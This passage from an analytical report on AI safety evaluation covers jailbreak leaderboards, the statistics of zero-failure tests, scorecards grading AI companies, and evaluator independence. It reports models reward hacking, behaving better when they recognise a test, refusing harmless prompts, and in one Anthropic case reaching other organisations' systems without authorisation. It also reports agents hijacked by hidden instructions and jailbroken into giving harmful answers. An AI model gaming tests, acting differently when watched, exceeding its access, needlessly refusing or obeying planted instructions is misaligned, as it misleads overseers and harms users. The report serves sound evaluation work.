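The difference between Grok and Gemini in the random search is too large to be noise, with 95% Wilson intervals of 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini. However, Grok 4.5 has a strength in biology that is not visible in the overall counts. The random search found no universal biology jailbreaks for any of the four models, and expert guidance produced ten against the earlier Grok 4.3 but none against Grok 4.5.

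The true counts may be higher because the AI model that graded the answers missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample of 600 answers that people also labeled. It rarely reported a false success. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, a jailbreak that worked on about 98% of requests would be recorded as working on 75%. The miss rate comes entirely from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, because people found no successful jailbreaks among 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The check therefore doesn't show how well the grader would spot a successful jailbreak of those two models. The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

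FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field tested. In the full report, however, $58 is the cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field, and none was universal in biology. The post also puts the cost for cybersecurity alone at $24, but the report's appendix, which models an attacker who needs just one reliable jailbreak, puts it at $206. The dollar figures therefore depend heavily on the method, but the models ranked in the same order under every method the researchers tried.

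### What zero failures can show

A model with no failures in a test may still fail in use. If each trial has a chance p of producing a failure, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate at about 3/n. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finding no universal jailbreak in a random sample of 1,000 jailbreaks would therefore give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share that are universal.

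That rate is low, but it could still leave many combinations that work. FAR.AI's library allows more than 100 million, so 0.3% would be about 300,000. An attacker who tried 1,000 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that works.

The bound also covers only random draws from that library, whereas a determined attacker chooses what to try. In FAR.AI's tests, expert guidance raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. No calculation from the random results could have predicted those figures. The 500 expert-guided attempts on Claude and GPT are also useful evidence, but the rule of three doesn't apply because one person chose them. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, because they cost more to run.

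People who can adapt their attacks do find failures. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports on a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents through hidden instructions. Some attempts succeeded against each of the 13 models. FAR.AI used a different kind of attack, so the results don't contradict each other. But the competition results support Zou's warning, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, that fixed tests give a false sense of security.

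FAR.AI's claim of a hundredfold difference in cost also needs care, because the $14,200 for Claude and GPT is a lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, and it grows with the number of attempts. If FAR.AI had tried 2,000 random jailbreaks and found no universal one, the limit would have been about $28,400, even though the models would have been no safer.

Safety tests also allow different numbers of attempts, so readers need to know how many each figure covers before comparing them. Gray Swan reports how often attacks on a model succeeded within 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Nemotron's 94.3% would mean about 17% per attempt and Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% about 0.16%. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) cites a success rate of about 50% within ten attempts, or about 7% per attempt on the same assumption.

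Conversation length also affects the results. Cisco, a networking company that sells AI security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with whole conversations. The attack success rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% in conversations, and the rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. The rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell by 34.74 percentage points. A ranking based on single messages could therefore mislead someone choosing a chatbot for long conversations.

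Some failures are too rare for a test of this size to detect reliably. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have missed all three about 98% of the time. Anthropic initially overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access, where it later found a fourth case.

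### Why 25 scenarios cannot separate close models

Gray Swan's reward-hacking rates come from 25 scenarios, so always cheating in one scenario adds 4 percentage points to a model's rate. That is more than GPT-6.2 Astra's 3.3-point advantage over the two Claude models. Astra's 0.8% rate also shows that each scenario was run several times, because one failure in 25 runs would be 4%.

Repeating the same scenarios can make a cheating rate look more precise than it is. Suppose a model attempts each of 25 scenarios 40 times and cheats in 41 of the 1,000 runs, or 4.1%. If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points. But if 40 of the 41 cases came from one scenario, the runs would mostly be evidence that the model cheats in one scenario out of 25. A margin calculated from the 25 per-scenario rates would be about 8 points. The same model might cheat far more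 often, or hardly ever, on another 25 scenarios.

This is the clustering problem described earlier for benchmark questions about the same passage. If the 41 cases were spread evenly over the scenarios, the smaller margin would be about right. A reader therefore needs the results for each scenario, or an interval calculated with the scenario as the unit. By the exact version of the formula above, a model that cheated in none of the 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to 11% of similar ones.

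The gap between the top and bottom models is much more certain. Even if Grok 4.7 always or never cheated in each scenario, the margin on its 50.9% would be at most about 20 points. That still leaves it far behind Astra and the Claude models, though not clearly ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Rates also depend on what the judge counts as cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes runs in which an agent wrongly believed it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it might not be cheating, since there were no answers to read. The wording of the instructions can also affect the rate. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 80% with the original instructions, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with an instruction to use only methods the designer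 probably intended.

### Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

FAR.AI's ranking uses only harmful requests, so a model that refused every request would come first. To account for this, Scale AI's Fortress benchmark reports both a risk score and how often a model refuses harmless prompts.

To calculate the risk score, a panel of three AI models answers four to seven yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contains a particular piece of usable information. The score is the average percentage of questions to which most of the panel answers yes.

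| Model | Risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.1 | 5.2% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 61.7 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

These older models show the trade-off between risk and needless refusal. o3 does better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both measures, with a lower risk score and fewer refusals of harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet are harder to compare because Claude 4 Sonnet's risk score is 5.1 points higher but its refusal rate on harmless prompts is 15.8 points lower. Claude 4 Sonnet is the better choice for anyone who thinks a point of needless refusal matters at least about a third as much as a point of risk (5.1 / 15.8 = 0.32). A medical school might think so, but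 the operator of a public chatbot for teenagers might not.

Scale AI ranks models by risk score alone, so a model can rise in the ranking by refusing more. It does publish margins of error and let models share a rank. Eight models share eighth place, with risk scores from 14.8 to 17.0.

Tests like this also need a definition of harm. In *Adversarial Robustness*, a ranking it retired in January 2025, Scale AI acknowledged that this definition differs between companies and products. For instance, a dating app may permit conversations that a general assistant should refuse. Scale AI therefore ranked models only on the kinds of harm it thought almost everyone would recognise, which made the ranking fairer but left out the disputed cases.

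### Whether safety scores measure general ability

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is named after. In 2024 Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability, according to *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026). One exception was MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of harmful choices in text-based games. When a safety benchmark tracks capability, a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, a problem Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing".

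A researcher can check whether a safety test mostly measures general capability by calculating the correlation between models' safety scores and their general capability scores. At a correlation of 0.9, capability accounts for 81% of the variation in safety scores (0.9²), and the safety test adds little information beyond a capability index. A larger model would then usually score better even if its developer had done no extra work on safety.

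A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. A model that knows more facts may really give fewer dangerous answers to medical questions, which benefits patients whatever the cause. The correlation matters more to someone who wants to know whether a developer has worked on safety, or whether a model would use its abilities for something harmful.

Later results are mixed. According to an automated news briefing, *The Arena* (2026), Zong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.572 between how well agents that use outside tools completed tasks and how well they resisted attacks. If that second-hand figure is right, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. The security vendor F5 found no simple trade-off among the top models in its August table. In its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 has a security score of 97.4 and an average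 performance of 23.7%, while Claude Opus 5 scores 94.7 and 56.3%. Claude Fable 5 scores higher than both models on both measures.

*Pressure Reveals Character* offers some evidence that models that do well on one kind of good behaviour tend to do well on others. It tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty and acceptance of human correction, and found that a single common factor explained much of the variation in scores. This is the best argument for giving each model one overall safety score. But the behaviours were all tested with one set of scenarios and AI-based scoring, which can make scores correlate, and the common factor might partly reflect capability. A single score could also hide large differences between tests, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's opposite results at FAR.AI and METR.

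### When a model recognises a test

All of these tests are more useful if models behave the same way in a test as in ordinary use, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the test runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the others, as it does in ordinary use. The test would show a misbehaviour rate of 1%, and more runs would make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to 5%.

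The rule of three also gives a weaker bound when a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model recognised 900 of 1,000 trials as tests and behaved well because of it, only the other 100 would be evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. With no failures in those 100, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 3% instead of 0.3%.

Evaluators can't easily tell which runs a model recognised as tests. Anthropic found signs of recognition in some runs of tests that simulated real deployments. It drew its main examples from runs in which the model didn't mention being tested, but warned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of recognition.

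Tests can also make problems look worse than they are. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that many alarming examples come from staged situations, in which researchers threaten a model with shutdown or give it a chance to escape oversight. Such a test can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often users will encounter it.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate in Gray Swan's tracker, which conflicts with thezvi's complaint, mentioned earlier, that the model chases an automated grader's approval. The test result may therefore not match the model's behaviour in ordinary use. Thezvi may also be wrong, the 25 scenarios may not cover the tasks he had in mind, or Astra may behave better when it recognises a test, and the published figures can't show which explanation is right.

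Arena tries to avoid the problem by studying agents during real tasks, when they have little reason to think a user's request is a test. But real tasks have no answer key, so an AI judge may miss a convincing false claim that the work is done. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes one way to handle this, in which the judge follows written rules for each kind of misbehaviour, marks hard cases as a "tough call", and separately flags severe cases, such as destructive actions that are difficult to reverse. Publishing those categories separately would show readers how much of a model's score depends on doubtful cases.

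### Why the large gaps still matter

Despite these limits, FAR.AI's main result is strong evidence. Of the same 500 expert-guided jailbreaks, 385 were universal for Grok 4.5 and none were for Claude Fable 5. Neither chance nor the grader's errors could plausibly explain that difference. A second evaluator, F5 (2026), also ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last for security on its leaderboard.

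Independent rankings also compare safeguards across companies, which developers rarely do themselves. FAR.AI notes that companies usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model, which shows whether they have improved but not whether they have caught up with rivals. Its accompanying Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists attacks that a model should withstand using defences other companies already have. A model that fails is clearly behind its competitors, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. A government could make such a standard a minimum requirement when buying AI services.

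The least safe models in a ranking may matter more to the public than the safest. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok instead, so a small improvement to the model with the strongest safeguards does little while a similarly capable model with weak safeguards remains available. Attackers can also use a public ranking to choose which model to try first. FAR.AI reduced that risk by sharing its findings with the companies before publication and withholding details of the successful jailbreaks.

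Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the company's tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. Some of the labs Gray Swan ranks are also its customers, and Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* ("This AI start-up's army of 15,000 hackers tests Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini").

There is not yet good evidence that these rankings have made any developer improve its safeguards. FAR.AI plans to test each major new model, which will show whether the next versions of Grok and Gemini score higher. A developer could raise its score by blocking only the attacks in FAR.AI's library, so a fair test of improvement would need some attacks that developers had not seen.

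## Grading companies on safety

A safety test shows how one model responds to certain requests, but not whether the developer would delay a release that failed the test or whether its employees could report a problem without losing their jobs. Company scorecards, which grade developers instead of models, are meant to cover these matters.

One widely reported scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on indicators in six domains.

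| Company | Risk assessment (6) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance (4) | Information sharing (10) | Overall grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | **C+** | **2.66** |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | **C** | **2.28** |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | **C** | **2.01** |
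| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | **D+** | **1.32** |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | **D-** | **0.88** |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | **D-** | **0.87** |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | **F** | **0.65** |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | **F** | **0.47** |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | **F** | **0.33** |

### From documents to a grade

The institute chose the companies partly by their rank on Arena's leaderboard in April 2026, so voters' preferences affected which companies received a safety grade. Its staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June from system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and outside safety benchmarks. They also sent each company a survey of about 35 questions, nearly half about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

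The staff sorted this evidence under 37 indicators, which are specific topics such as whether the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities or how it protects whistleblowers. For each indicator, the reviewers received a sheet listing what every company had disclosed. The sheet on tests for biological and chemical risks describes how nine biologists and two chemists probed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not Mentioned". A reviewer can't tell from such an entry whether the company ran no tests or ran some and published nothing.

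Each reviewer gave companies a letter grade in the domains that matched the reviewer's expertise, and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, and so on down to 0 for F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains:

overall score = sum of the six domain scores / 6

Every domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weight the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four governance indicators counts for 1/24 of the overall score and each of the ten information-sharing indicators for 1/60.

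The institute rounds down when it converts the scores back into letter grades. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, although one passage of the report gives the company a C+.

### How much the reviewers disagreed

OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because its score dropped 0.03 points from 2.31. If all seven reviewers had graded OpenAI in every domain, they would have given it 42 grades, and raising about three of those by one step, such as from C to C+, would have kept its overall grade at C+.

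Whether a difference of 0.03 points is meaningful depends on how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, and its account of the method doesn't give their spread or the number of reviewers in each domain. Suppose five reviewers gave a company B, B, C, D and D in one domain. The average would be a C, with a standard error of about 0.45 points. If reviewers disagreed that much in every domain, and the errors were independent across domains, the overall score would have a standard error of about 0.18 points. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind would be more certain than that figure suggests, because a strict reviewer lowers both companies' grades.

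In their published comments, the reviewers disagreed about companies with almost no public record on whistleblowing. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators and reported that the scorers, who used written criteria for every indicator, initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores (75.6%). They disagreed on the rest partly because the commitments were vaguely worded, and settled those scores by discussion.

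*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), which concerns ratings of business software, also recommends checking whether a rater's scores are nearly the same across unrelated qualities. If they are, a general impression of the company may have influenced all of them, which psychologists call a halo effect. Anthropic leads five of the six domains in the safety index and may deserve to, but outsiders can't test for a halo effect without each rater's grades.

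### What different weights would do

As with a composite index, changing the weights can reverse the order of two companies. For example, if company P publishes more about its work and company Q has a better record of preventing harm, P could rank higher when publication has more weight, and Q when preventing harm does.

| Domain | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B (3.0) | C (2.0) |
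| Current harms | C (2.0) | B (3.0) |
| Safety frameworks | B (3.0) | C (2.0) |
| Existential safety | D (1.0) | C (2.0) |
| Governance | C (2.0) | C (2.0) |
| Information sharing | A (4.0) | B (3.0) |
| **Score with equal weights** | **2.50** | **2.33** |
| **Score with harms and existential safety counted twice** | **2.25** | **2.38** |

P leads with equal weights and Q leads with the second set, although no reviewer has changed a grade.

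In the real index, the ranking of the top companies barely depends on how the domains are weighted. OpenAI is slightly ahead of Anthropic in risk assessment and behind it in the other five domains. If those five were weighted equally, risk assessment would have to count for more than half of the total for OpenAI to rank first. Google DeepMind's letter grade is no higher than OpenAI's in any domain.

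The order further down is less secure. Z.ai would overtake Meta if the weight on current harms rose from 17% of the total to a threshold somewhere between 38% and 49%. The threshold can't be pinned down further because the published letter grades don't give exact domain scores. xAI is seventh largely because of its F in current harms. Without that grade, it would be about level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

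### Why scores change between editions

The previous edition was the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) for winter 2025. Comparing the two gives the following changes.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 | Both times |
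| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Summer only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 | Winter only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 | Neither time |

Seven of the eight companies scored lower, which could mean that they behaved worse, disclosed less or faced stricter grading. Two of the eight winter reviewers left and one new reviewer joined. The institute also added two indicators under current harms, on serious incidents and military use. New indicators can't explain the lower grades in risk assessment, which kept the same six indicators. Six of the eight companies got lower grades there, and Anthropic and OpenAI both went from B to C+. The institute could narrow down the causes by publishing the average grades of the six reviewers who served on both panels, or by having the current panel regrade some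 of the old evidence.

Answering the survey may also have affected the grades. In both editions, the five companies that answered it took the top five places. Meta started answering and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped and fell from fourth to seventh. But companies that take safety seriously may just be more willing to answer. DeepSeek's score fell even further than xAI's although it answered neither time, so the fact that xAI stopped answering is not enough to explain its fall.

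Ranks also exaggerate Meta's progress. In winter, the companies in fourth, fifth and sixth place were only 0.07 points apart, so a small gain was enough to pass two of them.

### SaferAI's ratings

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, grades companies only on their safety frameworks, the documents in which they state which risks they will look for and what they will do about them. It checks the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria and gives each company a percentage.

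SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, the reverse of their order in the institute's index. A third project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI says the other scorecards also cover areas such as safety research and system cards, so the results complement each other. That explains the difference in overall scores, but not the difference on frameworks alone. The institute's winter panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ in that domain, even though the institute takes its indicators for it from SaferAI.

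The two scorecards differ mainly in how far apart they place the companies. SaferAI scored Meta and Google DeepMind one percentage point apart, which is less than a single criterion would be worth if all its criteria counted equally, so the two were practically level. The institute's summer panel moved closer to that view, giving Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-.

SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 companies had for each criterion. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying each other's rules, but would still fall well short of SaferAI's full standard.

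### Objections to the index

The index arguably rewards paperwork. The institute can't verify most of what companies report and assumes that their official documents are truthful. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the same edition that criticised the company for weakening its pledge to pause development if its models became too dangerous. One reviewer wrote that this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's framework was still the most detailed of the nine companies', and the panel apparently gave more weight to that detail than to the weakened pledge.

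In other domains, the reviewers looked beyond documents. They marked Meta down on governance for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though its whistleblowing policy was reasonable. Under current harms, they counted lawsuits over users' deaths against OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Disclosure also has some value because outsiders can hold a company to a published rule, as the reviewers did when they noticed that pause pledges had changed.

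The Future of Life Institute also has policy aims, and in early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. Three of the ten information-sharing indicators cover a company's stance on safety regulation, its answers to the institute's own survey, and its support for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can have good safety practices and still oppose such a ban.

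These three indicators probably have a modest effect on the overall score. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, going from F to A on one of the three would add about 0.07, and on all three about 0.2. That would have been enough to give xAI a passing grade, but not for OpenAI to catch up with Anthropic, which scored 0.38 higher. The institute chooses the indicators, the evidence and the panel, but the panel sets the grades. Its members include the founder of a group that campaigns for AI regulation, so a panel with other views might have been more lenient.

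Only seven reviewers graded the companies, and some domains had even fewer. Adding reviewers would reduce the noise in the averages but would not correct a bias they all share. Companies that skip the survey are also at a disadvantage, because reviewers see less evidence of their good practices. The institute would answer that it invites every company to respond and publishes the responses in full. A fairer scorecard could mark missing evidence as unknown and show the range of scores a company might have earned.

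The best defence of the index is the evidence it publishes. The grading sheets fill about 85 pages and compare companies topic by topic, with links to the original documents. A reader who distrusts the grades can still use the sheets to see, for example, which companies have published a whistleblowing policy.

### From a C+ to "the safest AI company"

The institute tells reviewers to grade against absolute standards, not on a curve, so a C+ is meant to be a mediocre grade even when no company scores higher. The report describes the strongest companies as "far from meeting adequate safety expectations".

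Much of the press coverage conveyed how low the grades in the AI Safety Index were. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened commitments and wrote that Anthropic had received "only a C+". eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) put the top grade in its headline, though Anthropic was just 0.04 points short of a higher one. In coverage of the winter edition, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) focused on failings across the industry, and Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, compared the index to a school report that no company would put on the fridge.

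*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) turned the grades into a different claim, opening by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world" according to independent experts. The article contrasted this with the company's reported link to a strike on a school in Iran, and soon described Anthropic as the best student in a weak class. A reader who saw only the opening would think experts had judged the company safe, although they gave it a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling far more powerful AI.

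The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* made the opposite change, presenting weak company practices as harmful products. Only one of the six domains deals with harm that has already happened. The grades also refer to models that companies soon replace. The summer panel assessed Google DeepMind on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the company's C does not cover the later Gemini 4 Carbon.

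The institute encourages some of this attention to rank. Its July 2025 press release was headlined *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025).

Companies have so far made some of the easier changes that the Future of Life Institute recommends. In the winter edition, the institute advised Meta to complete the survey, and Meta did so the next time. Anthropic had published its whistleblowing policy by summer, as it had promised. Either company might have made its change without the index. The institute presents its advice as ways to raise a score "with relatively modest effort", but some of it would restrict what a company can release. In both editions, it asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to replace vague danger thresholds with measurable ones. By summer, all three had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

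## Who pays independent evaluators and what they are allowed to see

The Future of Life Institute had to accept most company documents without verifying them. Evaluators with inside access can check some of the claims in those documents, but the developer usually decides who gets access and on what terms. Those terms affect what evaluators can find and what the public hears about it.

### What "independent" covers

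An evaluator can be independent in some ways but not others. The best-known issue is payment, because an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to upset it. The choice of tests also matters, because even accurately reported results can make a model look better than it is if the tests are easy.

Evaluators may also test a different model from the one customers get, such as an early version or one with its misuse filters switched off. Switching the filters off is the right way to find out what a model can do, but the result doesn't show how well the product's safeguards work. Evaluators also need enough time, and they need access to the model's reasoning traces, the text it produces while working through a problem. Without the traces, they can miss signs that a model recognised a test or planned to cheat. Someone also has to decide whether to publish the findings.

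METR's work on two OpenAI models in 2025 shows how better access can come with less freedom to publish. METR had relatively little time to test o3 before its release in April. For GPT-5 in August, METR saw reasoning traces and got OpenAI's answers to questions about the model's training, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR disclosed this condition, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI's review changed the report.

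The table compares four evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, are government bodies. The US government recently renamed CAISI, and the new name is abbreviated CAISSI. METR relies on donations and doesn't charge developers for evaluations. Accenture is a consulting company. The budget figures for the government bodies come from the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

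| | UK AISI | CAISI | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | UK government, roughly $80 million a year | US government, $10 million a year | Donors | Anthropic |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement, or by downloading open models | Six staff with access like an employee's | Access like an employee's, details unsettled |
| Limits on publication | Holds back sensitive details | White House officials ordered a halt in June 2026 | Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information | No reporting standard yet |

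Commercial evaluators can have other ties to the companies they test. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, and Scale AI's leaderboards rank Meta's models against their rivals. Scale AI also works with the US government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a joint test of 600 chemistry questions, on which Scale AI has scored about 30 models. Scale AI keeps the questions private to prevent contamination, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the test.

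### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for the core of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems in which Epoch AI later found many faults. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Under the agreement, OpenAI receives all the problems and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

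The public learned about OpenAI's role in stages. Epoch AI did not mention OpenAI when it announced the benchmark in November 2024, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. OpenAI gave permission shortly before 20 December, when it announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems, compared with 2% for the best earlier model. Epoch AI named OpenAI as its sponsor that day but did not explain who owned the problems, or who had seen the solutions, until January 2025.

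Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement either. Epoch AI's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. But a company can gain an advantage without training on a benchmark, for example by trying several settings on it and keeping the best, and OpenAI's rivals did not have that opportunity.

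The 50 problems with withheld solutions were meant as an independent check. The set was unfinished when the dispute began, as the Effective Altruism Forum user bruce pointed out, so nobody could have used it to check o3's December score. Fifty problems are also too few to reveal a modest advantage. If a model scored about 25% overall, its scores on those 50 problems and the other 250 would have to differ by about 13 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

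### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested OpenAI's newly released version of o3, which solved around 10% of the problems. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, wrote that the model had performed worse than OpenAI originally stated.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI's possible reasons for the difference in scores. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, given the model more computing time, or tested it on a different set of problems. It may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

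The change in problem set can't explain the whole gap if the newer set kept all the old problems. A score of 25% on 180 problems means the model solved 45. A model that solved the same 45 and failed every added problem would still score 15.5% on the newer set. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap is 15 points and its margin of error from the choice of problems is about 7.

The model had also changed. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports that OpenAI described the released version as "tuned for speed". OpenAI's research chief had said in December that the 25% came from aggressive computing settings, and the company's published results included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. OpenAI's claim may have been accurate for a version that customers never received. As with Llama 4 Maverick on Arena, the mistake was to treat the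 score as a measure of the released product.

Epoch AI published a result that embarrassed OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not control Epoch's testing, though it did decide when the public could learn about the funding.

### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

A government evaluator doesn't need a developer's money, but it may have its own interest in the result. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It compared them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. Ticong (2025) notes in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran downloaded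 copies of DeepSeek's models, so the results don't cover DeepSeek's own online service.

DeepSeek and US models differed most in security. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their tasks. The best US model also solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

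CAISI warned against turning these results into a general ranking. In disclaimers quoted by MeriTalk, it said the measurements had known limitations and that the report did not assert any model's "superiority over any other model". But in NIST's own announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The headline of South China Morning Post's *Tech war* included the words "security risk".

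Two news outlets changed CAISI's finding on cost when they reported it. CAISI found that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Tom's Hardware applied the figure to US models in general. MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more, but DeepSeek's best model actually cost 54% more, because the US model cost 65 cents for every dollar spent on it.

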